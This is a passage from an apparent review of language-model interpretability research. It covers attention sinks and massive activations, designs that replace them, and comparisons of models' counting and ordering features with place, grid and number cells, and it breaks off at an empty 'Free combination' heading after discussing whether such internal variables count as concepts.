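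Sun, Chen and colleagues compared massive activations to bias terms, constants that a network adds regardless of its input. If they are right, replacing a massive activation with its average over many texts should not make the model worse. A model that has an explicit constant should also not need to develop massive activations.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that these outliers matter more for how they scale everything else than for what they add. They extend the argument to outlier features, the channels with large values at almost every token, which they call residual sinks. Suppose a token's ordinary entries have a combined length of 3. If the outlier channel holds 4, the whole vector has length 5, and after normalisation the ordinary entries' combined length is 60 per cent of the vector's. If the channel holds 30, that share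 falls to about 10 per cent.

The outlier channel contributes little after normalisation. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the learned scale factor for that channel fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed close to 1. Under their theory, blocking large values during training should harm the model unless it has another way to scale its vectors.

### Nearby words and training gradients

Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens. A sink shrinks the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, so it can't change the balance between near and distant ones. But when nothing nearby matches, it can keep a head from giving much attention to distant tokens. For example, if the only tokens were 4,000 distant ones that each score −4, they would share all the attention. Adding a sink that scores 8 would reduce their combined share to about 2 per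 cent.

To test this, the researchers trained some models only on predictions late in long texts. When the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096 instead of all positions up to 4,096, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 per cent. However, the test texts had only 64 tokens, and this model had never been trained to make predictions so near the start. Measuring attention beyond position 1,024 would show whether the sinks had really gone. Increasing the maximum context from 1,024 to 4,096 didn't change the number of sinks. This doesn't fit Barbero and colleagues' results well, although the short test texts could also have hidden an effect.

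Chen and colleagues theorize that massive activations regulate gradients during training. Their 1-billion-parameter model with weaker gradients and smaller massive activations did about as well as an ordinary model on standard tests. It was better at finding one of several similar facts in long texts. At 8,192 tokens, its accuracy was 62 per cent, against 48 per cent for the ordinary model. If massive activations only regulated gradients, removing them from a trained model would do no harm, because it no longer computes gradients.

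### Training models without them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained many versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, changing one part of the design at a time. They report using 100 billion tokens, but the settings in their appendix (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
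| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

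Both changes to normalisation show that sinks don't depend on massive activations. DynamicTanh squashes each entry of a vector separately, so one large entry can't shrink the others, yet the model using it had more sinks than the standard model.

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number $g$ between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as a sink with a value of zero and a weight of $a_s = 1 - g$. This explains the differences between the gates. An input-dependent gate calculates $g$ from the vector at the current position, so a separate one for each head can do everything such a sink does. A gate shared by all heads can't turn down one head while leaving another active, and a fixed gate can't respond to the text. These results are the best evidence that sinks serve to turn heads down.

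The models with small heads are less informative because their perplexity was worse. It was worse partly because 32 small heads give a model less capacity for attention. But a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, which matches the standard total number of dimensions, still had a perplexity of 10.7, and 11 per cent of its heads had a sink.

Neither sinks nor massive activations are necessary for good performance, at least in models of this size and as measured by perplexity. They may still serve a function in models that have them. The gates made most sinks unnecessary by serving the same function in another way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are unavoidable in tasks where the correct output depends on a trigger. This is compatible with the gating results because a gate acts outside the softmax.

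Simply capping large values is more harmful. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and capped the values in the residual stream. With a cap of 100, training failed. With a cap of 1,000, the final loss rose slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. Models with gated attention depended less on large values. They could be trained even with a cap of 10, at a loss of 1.960 compared with 1.957 without the cap.

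The two groups disagree about DynamicTanh. Qiu and colleagues' version trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate they tried, 0.0005, with a loss of 2.216. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 for all the models in the table, which may be why their version was stable.

### Removing them from a finished model

A trained model performs much worse without its attention sinks. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, as a developer might to process an endless stream of text. Once the first tokens had dropped out, perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

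In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues set only the few massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, and average accuracy on a group of standard tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they set these activations to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent, as the bias theory predicts. The activations therefore have to be large but don't have to vary with the text. The drop in accuracy also shows that they do more than regulate gradients.

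Barbero and colleagues later found similar damage in a model trained with the same marker at the start of every text. When they removed the marker after training, the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which is an increase in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900.

These experiments show that trained models rely on sinks, but they don't identify the sinks' function. Removing a sink that held 60 per cent of a head's attention multiplies the head's other attention weights by 2.5. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, so several of the theories predict damage.

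Masked diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds and have no causal mask, are less sensitive to the removal of sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites Rulli and colleagues, who found that sinks in these models move or vanish between rounds and that masking the strongest ones does little harm.

Weakening sinks without removing them may even help. Shi and colleagues masked some attention input channels with large scale factors in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. This partly weakened the sinks, and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on each of the five tests. They advise against removing sinks entirely.

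### Designs that replace sinks

A small change to the softmax can also do the work of a sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal that Miller made in 2023 to add a constant to the denominator. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a learned version. If $z_{t,j}$ is the score that position $t$ gives to token $j$, the weights are

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,j})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{i \le t} \exp(z_{t,i})}.$$

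In Miller's version $b$ is zero, while in gpt-oss each head learns its own $b$. The new term has the same effect as an extra token with a score of $b$ and a value vector of zero. If 100 tokens each score −6, an ordinary softmax divides all the attention among them. With $b = 0$, they receive only 20 per cent in total, and the other 80 per cent goes to the new term instead of to a real token.

The gates that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested follow a design that Qiu, Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team used this design in Qwen3-Next, which Qiu and colleagues compared with three other open models.

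| Model | Replacement for sinks | Attention sinks | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated attention | Weaker | No, largest value 38.5 |
| gpt-oss | Learned softmax term | None on real tokens | No |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer open models may use other designs. All four still have residual sinks, which suggests that replacing attention sinks doesn't remove the need to scale vectors during normalisation.

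Qiu and colleagues added a second set of gates after each normalisation step. In their 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. A single gate for the whole vector reduced the residual sinks by a similar amount but hardly improved performance. The lower loss therefore seems to come from adjusting each channel separately rather than from the smaller outliers.

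Vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, also develop unusually large vectors at a few tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found these vectors mostly at background patches with little detail. When they added several learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, the large vectors appeared at the registers instead. These vectors held information about the whole image, so registers may do more than an ordinary attention sink.

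### Storing activations with fewer bits

Massive activations make quantisation harder. Quantisation saves memory and computation by storing numbers with fewer bits, and eight bits allow about 255 evenly spaced values. The largest activation in Llama-2-7B has a magnitude of 2,622, so these values would have to cover the range from −2,622 to 2,622 and would be about 21 apart. Any activation smaller than about 10 in magnitude would then be rounded to zero, and the median in that example was 0.2.

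Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their 1-billion-parameter models. With one fixed 8-bit scale for all the tokens in a layer, the ordinary model lost almost all of its ability to find facts in 2,048-token texts, while the model with smaller massive activations kept much of it. When the researchers recalculated the scale for each token, both models performed almost as well as at higher precision.

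## Comparison with place, grid and time cells and with human number sense

Unlike attention sinks, counts, distances and order codes have obvious counterparts in the brain. Neuroscientists have found neurons in rats and monkeys that respond to a particular place, moment, number or rank in a sequence. Gurnee and colleagues compare the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with place cells, and the features that track the space left on the line with boundary cells.

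### Neurons tuned to place, time, number and rank

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971 in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories. They recorded 76 units in freely moving rats, and eight fired mainly when the rat was in a certain part of the platform and facing a certain way. A place cell fires at one or a few locations in each environment. Two cells that fire at neighbouring spots in one room may fire at distant spots in another.

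Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. In 2005, Hafting and colleagues showed that each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells belong to a handful of modules, and those in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. A single module's activity is the same at places a whole period apart, but the combined activity of several modules with different periods can distinguish them. Along a line, for example, two modules that repeat every three and every four steps can distinguish 12 positions with only seven cells.

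*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells support path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements. In one experiment, removing a receptor from the brain region containing grid cells disrupted those cells in mice but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

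Solstad and colleagues (2008) found boundary cells in the same cortex. These cells fire when a rat is close to a wall, even when the enclosure is stretched. Lever and colleagues (2009) found cells in a neighbouring region that fire at a particular distance from a wall. These more closely resemble Haiku's features for the space left on a line.

Time cells fire at a particular moment in an interval. MacDonald and colleagues (2011) had rats remember an object through a ten-second delay, during which different hippocampal neurons fired one after another. If a rat is running, such a neuron might be responding to distance instead of time. Kraus and colleagues (2013) separated time from distance by varying treadmill speed, and found that most neurons responded to both. Researchers who study language models face a similar problem when the number of apples in a list rises with token position, because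 activity that seems to track the count may be tracking position instead.

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to number and order. Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002) trained monkeys to match displays of one to five dots, and about a third of the prefrontal neurons they recorded responded most strongly to one particular number. Xie and colleagues (2022) recorded thousands of prefrontal neurons while monkeys remembered a sequence of locations. The neurons' activity represented the first, second and third locations in separate low-dimensional subspaces.

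### A transformer that resembles a model of the hippocampus

The resemblance between transformers and the hippocampus has a mathematical basis in one special case. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, trained a transformer to move around simulated environments and predict what it would find next. If it sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west, it should predict the cat, because the four steps return it to where it started. The environments differed in what was where but shared a spatial structure, so the model could learn rules that apply to all of them.

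The researchers made three changes to an ordinary transformer:

1. A learned rule updates the position code after every step, replacing the usual fixed code. If $p_t$ is the current code and $a$ is the direction of the step, then $p_{t+1} = \sigma(W_a\,p_t)$, where $W_a$ is a learned matrix for that direction and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function.
2. Queries and keys come only from the position codes and share one matrix, while values come only from the observations.
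3. The query comes from the current position, and the keys and values come only from earlier steps. This is a small change for a language model, which already has a causal mask.

Attention then finds earlier moments when the model was in a similar place and returns what it observed there. After training, some units of the position code responded in grid-like patterns and others in parallel bands, as some neurons in rats do. Place-like units appeared at a different stage of the computation. If each stored memory has a unit that holds its attention weight, the softmax keeps all but a few of these units nearly silent, so each is active only around certain places. Their arrangement also changes between environments.

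The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an earlier model of the hippocampus, updates its location code by the same kind of rule. It stores each observation combined with the location code at that moment. Whittington and colleagues showed that if retrieval takes a single linear step and certain scale factors are constant, the machine returns

$$\alpha \sum_{j<t} (\tilde p_t \cdot \tilde p_j)\,\tilde x_j,$$

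where $\tilde p_j$ and $\tilde x_j$ are the transformed location code and observation at step $j$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. This is attention without the softmax. Suppose the machine saw a cat at (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1), and its current code is (0.8, 0.6). It returns a mixture that is 57 per cent cat. If a softmax is applied to ten times the same scores, the cat's share rises to 88 per cent.

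Whittington and colleagues base their claim on this derivation, not on how similar the units look. They also note that people with major hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so if part of the brain processes language as a transformer does, it may lie outside the hippocampus. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise compares transformers with the hippocampus by function rather than anatomy.

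The result shows that a transformer can work like a model of the hippocampus when its designers separate position from content and supply a rule for movement. Haiku does not have these changes, and the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model works this way.

### Where the character counter matches

The table compares Haiku's character counter with the animal codes.

| Property | Animals | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
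|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Place cells cover limited, overlapping areas | Count features cover limited, overlapping ranges |
| Larger values | Number neurons and time cells respond over wider ranges | Count features do too |
| Population activity | Often lies on a ring or another low-dimensional surface | Lies near a curve in six dimensions |
| Edges | Some cells fire at a set distance from a wall | Some features respond at a set distance from the end of the line |
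| Space | Usually two or three dimensions | One dimension |
| Updating | From the animal's movements, corrected by landmarks | Recomputed at each token from the text |
| Repeating fields | Grid cells | None reported |

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the analogies are not perfect. A major difference is how the estimates are updated. An animal that integrates its path carries errors forward from one estimate to the next. If each step adds an independent error of 1 centimetre, the typical error after 100 steps is 10 centimetres. Haiku's counting heads add up token lengths afresh at every token, so an error at one token need not affect the next. Researchers could check this by changing the count at a single token and seeing whether the counts at later tokens shift too. Gurnee and colleagues changed it at the last two tokens together, which doesn't test this.

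A grid cell fires at several separate places, while each of Haiku's count features responds over one range, so the wave-shaped principal components of the count are not evidence of a grid code. The ten oscillating neurons in the smallest OPT model are more like a grid module because their responses are shifted copies of one pattern. But they respond to token position, and no one has shown that the model updates them as an animal updates its grid cells.

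The widening of the ranges resembles Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference people can detect grows in proportion to the size of what they are judging. Nieder and Miller (2003) found that the tuning curves of number neurons have roughly the same width on a logarithmic scale. A neuron that prefers the number $p$ would then respond to $n$ items with strength

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln n - \ln p)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

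With $\sigma = 0.25$, a neuron that prefers 4 responds at above 61 per cent of its peak from 3.1 to 5.1, and one that prefers 20 does so from 15.6 to 25.7.

It is unclear whether Haiku's features widen in this proportion. One responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both ranges are about 20 characters wide. Weber's law would make the second about 24 wide, but these limits are too rough to distinguish 20 from 24.

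The ranges could also widen simply because small counts are more common. Every line that reaches 100 characters has already passed through 10. Suppose the frequency of count $n$ is proportional to $1/n$, and ten features divide the counts from 1 to 150 so that each covers an equal share of the cases. Each range then ends at about 1.65 times the value where it began, and the last one runs from 91 to 150. Any system that devotes more of its capacity to common values, whether it is made of neurons or attention heads, would therefore have wider ranges for larger numbers.

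### The dispute over grid cells in trained networks

Researchers have debated whether similar tuning indicates a similar origin. Several groups trained recurrent networks to integrate paths and found units that looked like grid cells. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that networks trained on this task develop hexagonal grids if their units can't have negative activity. This seemed to explain why animals have grid cells.

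In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, after training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received the velocities of a simulated animal in an arena 2.2 metres across and had to report the animal's position. Most learned to do this to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that passed a test for grid-like tuning.

Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when it had to output a set of artificial place cells, each with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, which real place cells lack. The width of the artificial cells determined the grid spacing, and almost every network developed only one module.

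The surround matters because it favours waves of a particular length. Suppose the profile of an artificial place cell is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one of equal area, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Along one dimension, the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is

$$e^{-k^2/2} - e^{-2k^2}.$$

This is 0 at $k = 0$, 0.47 at $k = 1$ and 0.01 at $k = 3$. A network that has to reproduce such profiles will do best with waves near $k = 1$, whether or not it integrates paths. When the units' activations can't be negative, combinations of these waves tend to form hexagonal lattices.

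Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory correctly predicts when grids appear. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, took this as support for their own argument, because the theory describes the outputs researchers chose to train on, not path integration. Networks without velocity input had developed grids when trained on the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some networks did not develop grids where the theory predicted them, and that whether grids appeared could depend on the random starting weights.

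*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) also reported grid-like tuning without path integration, in a network that navigated using images and had no memory. In a second network, the learning rate and a limit on the size of training updates strongly affected whether such units appeared.

Dorrell and Whittington's review gives path integration a larger role than Schaeffer and colleagues did, but only combined with other requirements. The table shows which code their calculations favour when there are few neurons and their activity can't be negative. A linear objective rewards separating positions further even when they are already easy to tell apart, while the non-linear one mainly rewards separating those that are easily confused.

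| | Linear objective | Non-linear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | Place cells | Cells with several irregular fields |
| Position and path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

With enough neurons, place cells are best in all four cases, so grid cells are not the most efficient code for position alone. Grid cells make path integration easy because all the cells in a module have the same pattern, so the network can determine which cell should fire next from the active cell and the direction of movement.

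The review also describes how brains and networks with similar tuning can differ in mechanism. In animals, the evidence favours a circuit in which some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement and shift activity to the next grid cell. Standard recurrent networks integrate paths using units that fire in parallel bands, and can still integrate paths without their grid-like units. Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that these networks divide the task into two one-dimensional problems. Dorrell and Whittington, who have worked on models of this kind, conclude that the brain and these networks use fundamentally different mechanisms.

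### Why similar codes may arise independently

No one trained Haiku to produce place cells, so the objection about output targets doesn't apply to it. But the analysis method may favour features that look like place cells. Sparse dictionary features can't be negative, and only a few are active at once. Dorrell and Whittington describe a proof by Sengupta and colleagues that, with unlimited neurons, place cells are the best non-negative code for a circular variable if nearby values have similar inputs. The dictionary's training objective is different, but the conditions are similar, so it could divide a smooth curve into overlapping ranges regardless of what produced the curve. Gurnee and colleagues also chose ten features for their smooth tuning. Unlike these dictionary features, place cells are individual neurons.

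The geometry of Haiku's boundary heads provides a more specific parallel. For path integration, a code $g(x)$ has to allow an update for every movement $\Delta x$. Dorrell and colleagues studied codes in which one matrix performs the update from any starting position:

$$g(x + \Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

They showed that such a code contains only a few Fourier waves. Boundary heads shift Haiku's count curve in a similar way, and that curve also consists mostly of waves. In *On the optimality of grid cells*, Papadimitriou (2016) proved that near-sinusoidal tuning curves are best for measuring small displacements in one dimension under Gaussian noise. He also showed that a second set of cells, out of phase with the first, can be used to calculate the displacement.

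Brains and transformers both need to shift a position, which could give them similar geometry without a common mechanism. An animal needs a different shift for each movement and uses the result as its new position, whereas a boundary head applies one fixed shift and uses the result only for a comparison.

### What people do in similar tasks

People judge the space left on a line by eye. Teghtsoonian (1971) put the smallest detectable difference in line length at about 3 per cent. On a line of 50 characters, this is 1.5 characters, compared with a typical error of 5 characters in Haiku's early estimate. The comparison is rough because people see both lengths, while Haiku must compute them from tokens. A closer human equivalent would be hearing a text read aloud and saying where each line should break.

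Readers use letter spaces as a unit without noticing. Morrison and Rayner found in 1981 that when people read the same text from different distances, their eye movements covered about the same number of letters, although the visual angle changed. This shows that the visual system is sensitive to letter spacing, but not that it keeps a running count of the letters in a line.

People can also estimate number without counting. Pica and colleagues (2004) asked speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language without words for exact large numbers, to compare clouds of dots. Their Weber fraction, a measure of the proportional difference people need to tell two numbers apart, was 0.17, compared with 0.12 for French speakers.

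The way errors grow can help identify how a person or model counts. If each item adds an independent error, the typical total error grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If the whole scale is slightly wrong on each attempt, the error grows with $n$. From 10 to 90 items, the first kind of error triples and the second grows ninefold. Cordes and colleagues (2001) found a pattern close to the first when people counted key presses aloud, and the second when they repeated a word, which prevented counting. One could apply the same test to Haiku by measuring its error separately at each character count, since the published figure of 5 characters combines all counts.

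People's estimates of time follow the proportional pattern. Rakitin and colleagues (1998) asked people to reproduce intervals of 8, 12 and 21 seconds without counting, and the spread of their responses grew roughly in proportion to the interval. Llama-3.1-70B's errors in sentence length don't clearly follow this pattern. Its median error at 24 words was below four words. If it was 3.5, proportional scaling would predict an error of about 1.5 words at a length of ten, but the model was almost always exactly right at that length.

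Human memory for order is more comparable to the ordering IDs in language models. Conrad (1960) found that when people recalling a list mistakenly included an item from the previous list, they often put it in the position it had held there. This suggests that people associate items with position codes and reuse those codes for new lists. Language models also reuse order codes across texts.

People and language models both tend to remember the ends of a list better than the middle, but this is weaker evidence of a common mechanism, because almost any ordered code with noise would produce the same pattern. Suppose the codes for positions are equally spaced along a line, and noise carries a code past the midpoint to a given neighbour 16 per cent of the time. The error rate is then 16 per cent for an item at the end, which has one neighbour, and 32 per cent for an item in the middle, which has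 two.

The monkeys in Xie and colleagues' study stored order differently from the language models that add an order label to each item. If a single group of neurons held the sum of two items and two labels, the total would be

$$f(A) + b(1) + f(B) + b(2),$$

which is the same when A and B change places. Separate subspaces for each rank avoid this problem. A language model can use simple labels because it keeps each item's vector at a different token. If it had to hold a whole list in the vector at one token, it would also need a code that binds each item to its rank, and researchers could test whether that code uses separate subspaces as well.

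## Whether bookkeeping variables are concepts

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps text, it tracks a quantity that programmers call the column number. People who write by hand rarely think of that number, but they notice when a line is nearly full. People can also track something they have no word for. English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", although few could state a rule for the order of adjectives.

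Neither fact settles whether a model's internal state is a concept. A language model is trained on a lot of text about columns, and it can define "column number" and write a program that prints one, so by everyday standards it has some grasp of the concept. The state that makes it break a line might be part of that grasp, or it might belong to a separate mechanism that tracks the same quantity.

### What philosophers require of a concept

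Gareth Evans proposed the best-known test for concepts, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is tired must also be able to think that Ann is tired and that Bob is tall. Evans limited it to combinations that make sense, which excludes "Tuesday is tall". A state that takes part in only one fixed computation fails the test.

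In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. He argued that subdoxastic states lack two features of beliefs, access to consciousness and inferential integration. Grammar is a common example. Suppose a speaker's brain uses a rule of syntax in every sentence, and a linguist tells her that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the rule is isolated from her beliefs.

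Access could exist without integration. A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is ready to judge that a principle of syntax is true and believes that it would prove Chomsky wrong, but who isn't disposed to conclude that he is wrong. So it makes sense to test a model for access and integration separately.

A state that fails these tests may still represent something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Evans introduced the term "nonconceptual content" into analytical philosophy. A state has nonconceptual content when its owner need not have the concepts required to describe what it represents. Philosophers have looked for such content in perception, in subdoxastic states, and in animals and infants. Evans thought information from the senses is nonconceptual and unconscious at first, and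 becomes conscious when it serves as input to a system that thinks and reasons.

Teleosemantic theories explain what makes a state a representation. In Nicholas Shea's version, set out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state represents something if it correlates with that thing and the system uses the correlation to perform a function that evolution or learning has kept in place. In a language model, that function comes from training. Because it has this function, the state can be wrong, as a smoke alarm is when a fog machine sets it off.

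Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that the approximate sense of number in infants and animals is already conceptual, contrary to those who reserve concepts for language-like thought. Number isn't a sensory quality such as brightness, and estimates of it guide several kinds of reasoning. Experiments that Barth and colleagues published in 2005 support her view. Preschool children could roughly add two groups of dots and compare the total with the number of tones in a series.

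Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that such estimates fail Evans's test because they are imprecise. An animal might be able to judge that 40 is less than 60 and that 43 is less than 63, but not that 40 is less than 43. Haiku's early character count has a similar limit. If two estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 characters, the model would order 40 and 60 correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, but 40 and 43 only 66 per cent. This objection is not decisive, since many ordinary concepts, such as "bald", also have vague boundaries.

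### Six variables and four tests

The table applies four questions drawn from these theories to the main bookkeeping variables. A dash marks a question that the experiments leave open.

| Variable | Can it be wrong? | Does it serve several tasks? | Does it combine freely? | Can the model report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | Yes | Yes | Only once in verbal form | Yes, when asked |
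| Remaining length | Yes | Yes, but always to end something | — | Unclear |
| Item count | Unclear | — | — | Often wrongly |
| Bracket depth | Yes, on one reading | — | — | — |
| Ordering ID | Yes | Yes | With any item, in one role | — |
| Attention sink | Probably not | Yes, but not as information | No | — |

### Being wrong

The clearest errors are in the character count. When "@@" appears in a line of prose, Haiku seems to count from the marker instead of the newline. By Shea's standard, this count is mistaken, because training kept the counting heads for their help in predicting newlines, and "@@" doesn't start a line in ordinary prose. The same reasons weigh against the alternative reading, that the state correctly records the distance from the last point where counting made sense.

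Remaining length involves a target and a countdown. The target that Llama-3.1-70B stores at "-word" should match the number in the prompt, so it is wrong if researchers patch in "six" where the prompt has "ten". But in relation to the output, the target is more like an instruction than a description. If the model writes twelve words instead of ten, it has missed the target without making the target false. The countdown, however, describes how much is left to write, so it can be wrong about the output.

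The evidence for item counts is weaker. A model's wrong answer doesn't show that its internal count was wrong, because a correct count may fail to reach the output. Most of the probes also can't separate the count from token position.

Whether a model's bracket-depth state can be wrong depends on what the state represents. In a long nested list, the entry that OpenAI's small Python model relies on accurately reflects the proportion of opening brackets but is too low as a measure of depth. Shea's theory supports interpreting the entry as depth, because the model chooses the right bracket only when the entry rises and falls with the nesting. This interpretation also explains why the model's choice in a long list is a mistake.

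An ordering ID is wrong when it links an item to the wrong place, as happened when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels of two countries. Even without intervention, models also make such errors in the middle of long lists.

An attention sink has a function, but it doesn't seem to track anything. A heart, similarly, can fail at its function but can't be mistaken. The best evidence that sinks do track something is that long runs of one repeated word create extra sinks in Llama-2, which looks like an error about where the text begins. But a sink works almost as well when newlines replace the first tokens, so it probably doesn't represent the beginning of the text.

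### Reuse in other tasks

Haiku appears to use its character count both to break lines and to compare the lengths of two lines, since "@@" disrupts both. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the keys of the countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B put words, characters and DNA letters on a common scale. This makes remaining length a better candidate than character count for Carey's kind of concept, an amount that doesn't depend on what is being measured.

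But a variable can be reused without being inferentially integrated. Someone who believes that the bank closes at five may leave work early, warn a friend or decide to pay by card. The countdown's only known use is to help the model finish something on time. Carey's case for number as a concept rests on its use in addition and comparison as well as on its abstractness.

Ordering IDs recombine more freely, since any name can pair with any place and the labels carry over from one subject to another. Within lists, this comes close to what Evans required. But in those experiments the model used the labels only to find a matching item. An informative test would be to change an ordering ID and then ask the model whether Bob came before Carol, or whether his place in the list was an even number.

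### What the model can report

Access to consciousness is hard to test in a machine, but researchers can test whether a model is able to report a variable. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the Haiku of the line-breaking study. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones $t'$, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

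$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final steps gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. The logit lens applies the same final steps without $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers.

Each token in the vocabulary also has a direction at each layer, so researchers can swap one word's direction for another's. When Sonnet had silently chosen "soccer" as its sport, swapping in the rugby direction made it answer "Rugby". The paper uses the term "J-space" for the part of an activation made up of a few such directions. For typical concepts, this part accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the concept's vector. Yet swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59 per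 cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

The researchers then returned to wrapped text and gave the model the same passage with three different tasks. They swapped the directions for all counts in the forties with those for the sixties. The table shows one of 11 passages.

| Task | Numbers in the readout | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the wrapped text | None | Line break in about the right place | Unchanged |
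| Give the character count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

"F" stands for "forty-six" and "S" for "sixty-six" or any other number in the sixties. An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, so the answer of 65 is off by one. The other passages gave similar results. The model therefore puts the count into words when a question requires it, but can wrap text without doing so.

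The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readout contained no numbers during wrapping and there was little to swap. A similar experiment with languages avoids this problem, since the model had "Spanish" in its readout while reading a Spanish passage, whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. So a word can be in the J-space even when the task doesn't depend on it.

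The method also detects almost nothing in the first third of the layers, while Haiku's count is already clear after layer 1, so the experiment can't show how the early count turns into a word. And it doesn't show that the reported number comes from the count used for line breaks, since the model could count again in another way. Researchers could test this by shifting the early count and asking the model for the number. The "@@" errors in Haiku's comparisons of lines suggest that questions about length do rely on the early count, but in those tests the model didn't have to name a number.

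Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the wrapping result with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. The comparison is imperfect because asking blindsight patients about an object doesn't make them see it. The count is more like information that a person isn't attending to but could. When the researchers told the model to silently count the characters in each line, "forty" appeared in the readout at the end of a 40-character line, along with near misses such as 39, 41 and "fifty". Such instructions don't work reliably. In Claude Opus 4.5, 14 to 56 per cent of the leading numbers in the readout were correct, depending on the wording of the instruction.

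These results fit Evans's account of perception well, and Gurnee and colleagues had already described Haiku's counting as a form of perception. On Evans's account, the count would have nonconceptual content while the model wraps text, and a question makes it available to more general reasoning. This is a claim about function, and the 2026 paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

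There is little evidence about whether models can report other bookkeeping variables. When the researchers asked Sonnet to count to five and introspect, its readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The model had apparently put its progress into a form it could report, but this is a single example and was not tested with an intervention. In other studies, models often misreported how many words they had written.

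### Free combination

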